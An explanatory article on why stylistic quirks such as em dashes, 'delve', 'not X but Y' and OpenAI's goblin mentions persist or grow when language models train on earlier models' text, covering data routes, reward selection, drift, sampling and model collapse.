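# Why some stylistic quirks grow when language models are trained on earlier models' text

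## How does a quirk get from one model into the next?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from existing text. People wrote nearly all of the text used to train early models. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a growing share has come from other models, partly because model-written text has spread across the web and partly because developers generate it on purpose. Later models can pick up stylistic habits from this text. If a model uses the em dash or the word "delve" far more often than people do, a later model trained on its output may show the same habit equally strongly, more strongly, or not at all.

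### How a model learns to write

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The Stanford lecture slides *Large Language Models* describe its training as learning to guess the next word. The model receives a passage and predicts what follows. A training procedure then adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually comes next slightly more probable. Developers call the first and longest round of this training pretraining. The procedure doesn't separate a passage's content from its style, so if the passages have a dash where other writers would put a comma, the dash becomes more probable in such places.

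To produce text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and whoever runs the model can adjust it. One setting, temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 turns a choice between two words at 60% and 40% into one at 69% and 31%. Nucleus sampling instead excludes improbable words, so that at a setting of 0.95 the model draws only from the most probable words that together hold 95% of the probability.

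A model that has only been pretrained continues texts but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they apply the same next-word training to prompts paired with example responses. In preference optimisation, they train the model to produce responses that rank above others according to a person, another model or a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

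Most companies don't publish the details of this sequence, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a shorter "midtraining" stage used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The smaller reasoning model then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. An earlier model's text can enter at any of these stages.

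### The routes for model-written text

The least deliberate route is through the public web. Someone publishes what a model wrote, a crawler saves the page, and the page ends up in a later model's pretraining data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web that many developers use. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share is much higher on English-only pages (33%) than on pages without English (17%), and higher on the sites with the fewest important links (27.5%) than on the most central ones (11.6%).

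Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new English pages, which the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share across the whole web can be lower because it includes older pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, put the share for July 2026 at over a third of English pages published since ChatGPT's release and 10% of all English pages.

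That 10% is hard to reconcile with the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages, since both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages, added a second detector and corrected for errors, whereas Pew reports the raw share of flagged pages. Correcting for missed pages could explain the whole gap only if the detector missed more than two AI pages for each one it caught. The teams may also have used different thresholds for counting a page as "edited by AI". For English pages, any estimate between 10% and 33% is defensible.

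The share of model text in a training set also differs from its share on the web. Developers discard duplicates and repeat the documents they rate highly, as Ettinger and colleagues did, and a filter that favours well-linked sites would admit a smaller share of model text than the web contains. Dolezal and colleagues expect the web's changing make-up to affect pretraining but mostly not the later stages, which rely on newly generated data. Models very often generate that data, however, so quirks can still spread through those stages.

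Developers also generate such text in bulk for pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a small Mistral model write textbook chapters and rewrite web pages, either in clear encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers. They trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds natural text reached a given level of accuracy in next-word prediction five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text alone brought no such gain, and textbooks alone did worse. Developers therefore have a good reason to let one model write about 30% of a corpus. That model's habits then run through the whole synthetic portion, whereas text on the web mixes the habits of many models and human editors. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company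 PleIAs, describes models trained entirely on synthetic text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

Quirks can pass even more directly through distillation, in which developers fine-tune a "student" model on a "teacher" model's responses. This practice has become ordinary. In the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, people wrote many of the prompts, but two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out answers that mentioned other developers. However, a recurring sentence structure is much harder to find and remove than a company's name, and several experiments indicate that such patterns do get through.

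Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, then compared how well each adapted version predicted text from six student models with known teachers. They identified the right teacher family every time, with between 63% and 94% of each student's texts attributed to it. Two students of GPT models had started from different base models and both still resembled GPT, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from the base models. Further training does not necessarily remove the resemblance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested models that other groups had made by training students of DeepSeek-R1 further with SFT, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and its method identified the documented teacher in every case.

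This kind of resemblance is correlational evidence. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment because the researchers planted the pattern themselves. They gave the teacher a watermark, a statistical pattern in its word choice that readers do not notice and that does not improve its answers. They then had the teacher continue 40,000 snippets of web text and fine-tuned a student on the results. The student acquired the watermark, and their detector recognised about 80% of its texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked teacher.

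Transfer is not inevitable, though. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counts some teachers' stock phrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 sampled responses. The paper also cites earlier work in which a customised prompt for the teacher suppressed such markers, leaving less for a student to copy.

Reinforcement learning produces many scored answers, which developers sometimes reuse as SFT examples or preference data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such reuse as part of the loop that made ChatGPT mention goblins more and more often.

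The remaining route is preference data, where earlier models can write the candidate responses or rank them (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*). For Olmo 3's reasoning models, a large Qwen model wrote all the chosen responses and a tiny one wrote all the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues had found that further SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo worse, but the same kind of answers helped when paired with bad ones, because the useful signal was in the contrast. Such pairs therefore do little to reinforce a quirk that both Qwen models share equally, but they do reinforce one that the larger model uses more often, whether or not anyone wanted it.

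### What counts as a quirk, and what counts as growth

A quirk is a word, punctuation mark, construction or tone that a model uses noticeably more often than a stated baseline, such as human text or an earlier model. The baseline is needed because everyone uses dashes, so a rate of 11 per 10,000 words means little on its own. Bestvater and colleagues found that on web pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

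Those figures describe the web, and they can rise without any model's habit becoming stronger. If models use twice as many dashes as people and never change, the web's average still rises as models write a larger share of its text. Measuring growth in the models themselves requires comparing generations. A generation is one model in a sequence where each model learns at least partly from text the previous one produced. Amplification means that a quirk's rate rises from one generation to the next, persistence means that it stays about level, and decay means that it falls.

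Calling a quirk's rate "about level" requires a margin for chance. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain some phrase and a researcher checks 1,000 answers per generation. Chance alone moves each measured rate by around 0.4 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 2.5% could be chance. Roe and colleagues, who study broader traits such as flattery or superstition, use a strict rule. Another model scores each answer for the trait on a scale up to 100, and they call the trait amplified only if its average score in the fourth cycle or later is at least 15 points above that of the first model trained to have it. They call persistence "maintenance".

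A sequence of generations can also run in two ways. In restarted training, every generation starts from the same original weights and learns from its predecessor's text, so only the text is passed on. Roe and colleagues ran their SFT experiments this way. In continued training, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, so the effects of earlier rounds can accumulate in the model as well as in the data. Liu (2026) used continued training in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*. Each generation of a small model wrote 3,000 short texts, Liu fine-tuned that same model on them, and the fine-tuned model wrote the texts for the next round. This is also self-training, in which a model learns from text that it or its direct predecessor generated.

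### Why copying alone does not make a quirk grow

It is tempting to think that repetition by itself must strengthen a habit, as an echo builds up in a loudspeaker. The arithmetic says otherwise. Take a model that opens 2% of its answers with "Great question", and let it write 100,000 answers for its successor. About 2,000 of them have the opening. Let p be that share, here 0.02, and q the probability that the successor gives to the opening. Next-word training minimises the average penalty

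−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest exactly when q = p. A successor that learns perfectly therefore also opens 2% of its answers this way. If it samples at temperature 1, without any cut-off, so does the next one, and the tenth.

Human text in the mixture lowers the rate. Suppose people use the opening 0.1% of the time and the model's answers make up 24% of the training text. The successor's rate is then 0.24 × 2% + 0.76 × 0.1%, or about 0.56%. The successor still has the quirk, since its rate is more than five times the human rate, but it uses the opening less often than its predecessor did. Raising the share of model text brings the successor's rate closer to 2% but never above it.

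Any lasting change beyond this dilution needs another cause, and there are four candidates. The first is drift. Each generation learns from a limited sample, in which a rare habit may by chance be overrepresented, underrepresented or missing. The second is sharpened sampling, in which a low temperature or a nucleus cut-off makes the model's most probable choices more frequent in the generated text than its own probabilities would predict. The third is the learner's biases. When training is imperfect, the successor's rate may end up closer to what its design and earlier training make easy than to the rate in the data. The fourth is selection, in which people, reward models or filters keep responses with the quirk more often than responses without it.

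Drift and sharpened sampling are also among the proposed causes of model collapse, the loss of rare content, diversity or quality when models are repeatedly trained on model output. None of the four causes necessarily makes a given quirk more common, and two of them can counteract each other.

Some of the experiments on these causes involve no training. In a transmission chain, researchers give a model a text to rewrite, pass the result to the same or another model to rewrite again, and continue for many steps. The weights stay fixed, so if the tenth version is full of dashes, a tendency that each model had from the start has acted on the text ten times. In a chain of trained models, the weights change at each step, and the tendency changes with them. Transmission chains need far less compute and can reveal a bias too faint to see in a single answer, but only training can show whether the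 next trained model would have that bias more strongly.

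## Where did the known quirks of deployed models come from?

Researchers need the training data and the rewards to trace a quirk to its cause, but commercial developers rarely publish them. Outsiders can usually only count words in a finished model's output and compare it with human writing or another model's output. The goblin quirk in OpenAI's models is the best documented case because the company could search its own training runs. The evidence on "delve", "not X but Y" and the em dash is thinner and points to different stages of training.

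### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was much alarmed by the increases at the time, and OpenAI does not give absolute rates.

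Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the company investigated their source. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each set by a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

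A playful prompt might bring out some goblins on its own, so OpenAI checked whether training had added to them. It used its coding agent, Codex, to go through answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, and compared the scores of answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, the result can't be explained by goblins turning up in tasks where every answer scored well. The goblin answers may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, but either way training made the word more frequent.

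The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower level without it. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's behaviour in general.

It also describes a loop through which the habit could reinforce itself. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain goblins. The model then writes goblins into more of its training answers, and developers reuse some of those answers as SFT examples. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

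OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction tells the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes outside confirmation from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Arena used no such instruction when it plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words.

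An instruction like this suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction. The investigation's counts end with GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether the new reward and the filtered data worked on later models. Other habits have appeared since. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a report in which Connor Frank of Vals found that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves".

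### Did reused text spread the goblins?

GPT-5.5 may have learned to mention goblins from SFT examples that earlier models wrote, or rewards may have produced the habit again during its own training. OpenAI's evidence fits both explanations. Goblin mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt over the course of training, so reused text isn't needed to explain the rise. The SFT search shows that GPT-5.5 could have inherited the habit, but OpenAI does not report how many creature examples there were or what share of the data they made up. Since GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had identified the faulty reward, that reward may have affected it too. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice with the same rewards, once with the creature examples and once without, but it has published no such experiment.

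Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a partial test on small open models. They fine-tuned each model under one fixed system prompt on answers that all mentioned goblins, then counted how often it mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was a persona, the habit rarely spread. Averaged over three such prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. One of the personas was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit mostly stayed within that prompt too. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit did spread, and one model mentioned goblins in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues argue that a habit spreads when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default one, and they found that pattern across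 four behaviours and 120 fine-tuned models.

On that evidence, rewarding goblins only under Nerdy should not have spread them to other prompts. Training history may explain why it did. In a second experiment, the team first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then continued training under a persona prompt. Goblins then appeared in 68.0% of answers under other prompts. The first stage alone had produced 46.4%, so the persona training added more than 20 percentage points outside its own prompt, compared with almost nothing in a model without that history.

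If OpenAI reused goblin answers without the Nerdy prompt attached, those answers could have served as the first stage and helped the effect of later rewards to spread, so the two explanations would work together. This is an inference from models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on data with a goblin in every answer, whereas OpenAI's goblins came from reinforcement learning and were far rarer. One remedy for developers is to penalise changes to the model's behaviour under its default prompt, which in the same study cut the spread from 39.4% to 4.5% and left the habit intact where the researchers wanted it.

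### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Readers noticed "delve" because its use in scientific papers rose suddenly. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in scientific abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, while "underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45.2. They also tested the smaller GPT-4o mini, which overused "delve" less and "underscore" much more, so the set of overused words was already changing from model to model.

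Their search for a cause was inconclusive, according to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026). They found no evidence that the architecture, the sampling method or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback, meaning preference training based on people's rankings.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base version of a small Llama model, which Meta had only pretrained, with the "instruct" version, which Meta had trained further. They had both versions continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Earlier research had identified 32 words as typical of AI, and the instruct version used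 28 of them more often than the base version did. Most of the overuse therefore arose after pretraining.

This doesn't show that human feedback caused the overuse, because Meta's further training also included SFT. Juzek and Ward set SFT aside because nobody had shown that it causes overuse, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) has since reported a case. An open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, was asked to "pick a word" 200 times at each stage of its training. The base model never picked "serendipity". After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%, and DPO and reinforcement learning then reduced its share to 7% and 2%. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain the word. In some of them, a made-up tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Picking a word without any context is an unusual task, and the overuse of "delve" may have a different cause. But the example shows that comparing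 a base model with its finished version can't identify which training stage caused a difference.

Juzek and Ward also tested raters' preferences directly. They had the instruct model write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that had many of the suspect words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 of their choices. The raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

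That evidence is weaker than it looks. The test used to rule out chance treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. The study also reports a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and the estimate and test statistic for that model imply a 95% interval of about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The raters also never saw "delve", because the study excluded all abstracts containing it or any of 20 other notorious words that readers had begun to react against. Readers may have begun to react against "nuanced" too. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained it, raters preferred that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Human feedback remains a plausible cause, since selection can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, but nobody has yet shown that raters prefer "delve" itself.

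### "Not X but Y"

The evidence that evaluators favour a quirk is more direct for the contrast "not X but Y". Counting its uses is not enough to identify a tic, because people also use the contrast to correct misunderstandings. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By that definition, OpenAI was right not to treat mentions of frogs as a tic.

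In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*. They found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in 5,285 answers from five commercial models as in a collection of human texts, though these multiples are rough because the human texts answered different prompts. They then checked 307 uses for whether anything in the context had raised X and whether rejecting it added information. A Claude model labelled the uses, and the researchers audited the labels. Of these uses, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, and 1.3% were wrong. A third of 33 human uses were unnecessary.

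They next checked whether reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, would encourage the habit. Five reward models scored each answer in its original form and in a reordered one, "Y, not X". Where the contrast was unnecessary, three preferred the original in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth leaned toward the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Both versions reject X, so the test measures only a preference about word order. It doesn't show whether the scorers prefer answers with the contrast to answers without it.

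In a second comparison that does address this, two language models judged the original against a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average of 0.63 even when nothing in the context had raised X, and GPT-6.1 gave it 0.52. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the contrast was needed. Peng and colleagues also report that both SFT and preference optimisation tend to make the construction more frequent in open models. Selection by evaluators is therefore a well-supported explanation here, although nobody outside the companies knows which scorers were used to train the five commercial models.

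The evidence for English is less clear. Boggia compared three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for people, but in informal question-and-answer writing they used it only 1.3 times, against 8.2. The other five genres showed no clear difference, and neither gap would remain statistically significant after correcting for seven tests. Boggia attributes the models' use of the construction to promotional text on the web and to raters who reward confident phrasing. Both explanations are guesses, as Boggia acknowledges for the second, and the essay includes no comparison with a base model. If raters rewarded the construction in every genre, its scarcity in question-and-answer writing would be hard to explain.

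### The em dash

The em dash quirk has at least three proposed origins. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces it to markdown, a way of formatting plain text in which hyphens mark list items and dividing lines. Markdown is standard on GitHub and other sites that supply much of the training data. Freeburg argues that models learn from it to mark boundaries with dashes. A request for plain prose removes the headings and bullet points, but the em dash remains because it is also ordinary punctuation. Later training strengthens or weakens the tendency.

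To test this, Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The table lists em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the models.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
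| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 stays within what some human writers do.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept using dashes despite the instruction, but punctuation of any origin would probably persist under an instruction that doesn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using them, which the theory can explain only by attributing the drop to Anthropic's later training. Freeburg admits the difficulty that a high rate can be explained as a tendency that training amplified and a low rate as one that training suppressed. The one base model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, about a sixth of the human average and far fewer than one would expect if markdown had created a strong tendency to use dashes.

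The second proposal, which Freeburg credits to Sean Goedecke, is that models picked up the dash from digitised nineteenth-century books, written when its use was at a peak. The third is that the dash looks educated and raters reward prose that sounds clever. Freeburg objects that semicolons are just as prestigious but easier to suppress with instructions, though the experiment did not count semicolons. It also did not count dashes in any training corpus, which would be the obvious way to compare the markdown and old-book explanations. All three explanations could be partly true.

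The evidence for the role of later training is stronger. OpenAI's rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and had fallen sharply by GPT-5.4, and Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged adjusting the frequency in response to users' preferences. Mentions of goblins, however, increased in GPT-5.4. Since one quirk declined while another grew in the same product, whatever drives them must act on particular habits.

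### Em dashes in people's documents

Em dashes have also become more common in documents that people publish under their own names. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 medical preprints on medRxiv. The share with at least one em dash in the Discussion section was 4.23% before ChatGPT's release and 11.58% after it. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. Em dash use barely changed in acknowledgments and data statements, which few people would bother to polish with a chatbot.

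A companion study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), found a similar delay in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The rate of unspaced em dashes stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.22 in 2025. New members cannot account for all of the increase, since the rate rose from 0.103 to 0.192 in a single year in 224 offices present throughout. Staff changes after the 2024 election might account for some of it. Czuma calls the result exploratory because the study failed one of its own checks on data cleaning.

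These curves count documents, so, like the dash counts for the web, they can rise simply because more people use an unchanged model. They also depend on which chatbot a writer chose and how much of its output survived editing. A rise therefore doesn't establish that a quirk grew from one model to the next. The models did change in these years, and GPT-4.1's high rate may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but document counts cannot separate that from wider use. Showing that models inherit the quirk would require comparing a model trained on text containing an earlier model's dashes with an otherwise identical model trained without that text.

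People can also pick up a model's habits without pasting in any of its text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened for unscripted talk, and found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favours increased abruptly after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief conversation with a chatbot led participants to start using its words. Removing every machine-written page from a training set would therefore still leave some of the habit, in sentences that people wrote themselves.

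## What does repeated copying do when nothing favours the quirk?

If a model opens 2% of its answers with "Great question", a finite sample of those answers will rarely contain the opening exactly 2% of the time. When a successor is trained on that sample, the quirk's rate can therefore drift, even if the sampling settings, the learner and the raters neither favour nor disfavour it.

### Drift

Suppose a feature has rate p, the current model writes N independent passages, and the next model learns exactly the rate it finds in them. The number of passages with the feature then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Three formulas follow:

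expected next rate = p

variance of the next rate = p(1 − p)/N

chance that the feature is missing altogether = (1 − p)^N

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) derives them for a model that draws single words. The process is the same as Wright–Fisher drift, the standard population genetics model of how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a population of fixed size.

With N = 3,000, the number of texts per round in Liu's self-training experiment, a habit found in 2% of passages typically moves by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. A feature found in one passage per 1,000 appears three times per sample on average, but about 5% of samples don't contain it. That share rises to about 74% for a feature found in one passage per 10,000. In this model the loss is permanent, because a successor trained without examples of the feature gives it no probability.

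The expected rate stays the same even though the feature disappears three times out of four, because the rate rises in the remaining cases. A single occurrence in 3,000 passages is more than three times the original rate, and the average over all the samples that contain the feature is nearly four times the original. Drift can therefore produce a striking rise in a rare quirk, especially for an observer who only notices quirks that have become more common.

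Drift is unlikely to produce the same rise again and again. If each generation's text completely replaces the last, eventually only one option remains, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. The chance that a given option is the one that remains equals its starting share. A phrase that starts at 2% takes over in about two runs out of a hundred and disappears in the rest, so its average share over all runs stays at 2%. In the short term, a fairly common habit is about as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance that it rises in all of ten independent runs is roughly one in a thousand. Drift is therefore a poor explanation for many models overusing the same word, unless they share an ancestor. If they do, a chance excess in that ancestor's output can reach all of them.

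Sample size also limits what drift can explain. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original corpus. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar calculation to the roughly one quadrillion words and word pieces of public text, and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before total collapse began to show. Drift is often weak even in fine-tuning sets, which are far smaller. In the 2.3 million SFT examples for Olmo 3's reasoning model, a phrase that occurs once per 10,000 examples would appear about 230 times, give or take 15. Drift matters most in experiments with a few thousand examples, and it can hardly explain why several commercial models overuse em dashes.

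### How well drift describes trained models

The formulas assume a learner that reproduces frequencies exactly. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how far trained models depart from that assumption. The simplest model tested was a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. Le trained it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a corpus of the same length, trained the next model on that corpus, and continued for twelve generations. By then the text contained only 20% as many different rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) as the first corpus. A calculation using only word frequencies and sample size also gave 20%. The calculation was never off by more than three percentage points for any mixture of human and model text, or in a parallel run on *Moby-Dick*.

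When fresh human text made up 10% of each corpus, coverage settled at 49%, although the fresh text itself contained only 15% of the rare words. Coverage was higher than 15% because a word that returns through the human text often survives several rounds of copying before it is lost again.

Neural networks departed from the calculation in both directions. A small network that writes letter by letter kept only 4% after six generations, because it misspelled most rare words as soon as it began to write. OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, kept 59% after ten generations, compared with the 33% predicted from drift. Le's main candidate explanation is that training restarted from the original pretrained weights, which already held many of the words missing from the corpus. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trained network as Wright–Fisher drift plus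 a measurable bias. Unlike drift, such a bias can push every run in the same direction.

Even in a pure counting model, chance loss can indirectly help common phrases. Riis studies models that predict the next word from the longest run of preceding words they have seen before. As rare runs drop out of the corpus, these models fall back on shorter ones more often, and their prose becomes more generic. Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, work this way.

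### Sharpened sampling

A low temperature favours whichever option is already ahead. With two options, it is easiest to follow the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Temperature T multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, so at 0.8 the factor is 1.25. If the successor copies the sharpened distribution exactly and then also writes at 0.8, the factor applies again, and after t generations

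log-odds = 1.25^t × starting log-odds.

A 60/40 split has log-odds of about 0.41. It becomes 62/38 after one generation and 78/22 after five. After ten, the log-odds have grown by a factor of 9.3 and the split is about 98/2. An even split stays even.

Sharpening can make a quirk more common even if it is rare in the text as a whole, because the effect depends on the quirk's probability at each point where it could occur. Suppose a model uses a dash in 35% of the places where either a dash or a comma would do. If the probability is 35% in every such place, ten generations at a temperature of 0.8 cut the dash to 0.3%. If it is 60% in half of the places and 10% in the other half, the average is still 35%, but the dash becomes nearly universal where it started at 60% and nearly disappears where it started at 10%, so its overall rate rises to about 49%.

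Nucleus sampling sharpens a distribution by removing the least likely options, without changing the relative odds of those it keeps. With a cut-off of 0.95, a 60/40 choice stays the same, but a 96/4 choice becomes 100/0.

A quirk of several words, such as "not just X but Y", can't be treated as one option with one probability, because the model chooses it word by word. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that applying a low temperature to each word does not have the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Word-by-word sampling at low temperature tends to favour a word that leads to many less probable continuations over one that leads to a single very probable continuation.

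Copying is also not exact in practice, and this can matter more than the sampler. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds of continued training. They sampled at temperature 1 with a nucleus cut-off of 0.95. In theory, a model trained on exact samples of its own output should stay the same on average, just as perfect copying keeps a 2% habit at 2%. But in this experiment, the entropy of the answers (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability) fell by 60% over four rounds.

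The nucleus cut-off caused only part of that. The model's word choices were so one-sided that the cut-off left a single candidate for 73% of them at the start and 90% by the end. Removing the cut-off raised the share of entropy kept per round from 80% to 86%, while training on each answer once instead of twice raised it to 94%. With one sampled answer per question, a second pass pulls the model towards that answer and away from the others it could have given. Entropy stayed flat in a run with both changes, as the theory predicts, though Sumit and colleagues ran this version only once. A loop with the temperature set to 1 can therefore still sharpen if the model trains on each answer twice.

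### The founding experiments on model collapse

Drift and sharpening together account for much of what was reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made model collapse widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. The paper identifies finite sampling, which is drift, as the main source of error. The other two sources are the limits of what a network can represent and imperfections in the training procedure.

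Their language experiment used OPT-125m and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, then split the original text into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations became the next generation's training set. In one version they used no original text after the first generation, and in another they added a random 10% of the original text each time.

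The models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but only slightly when 10% of the original text was kept. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits whose tails were black, white, blue, red and yellow. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict a text.

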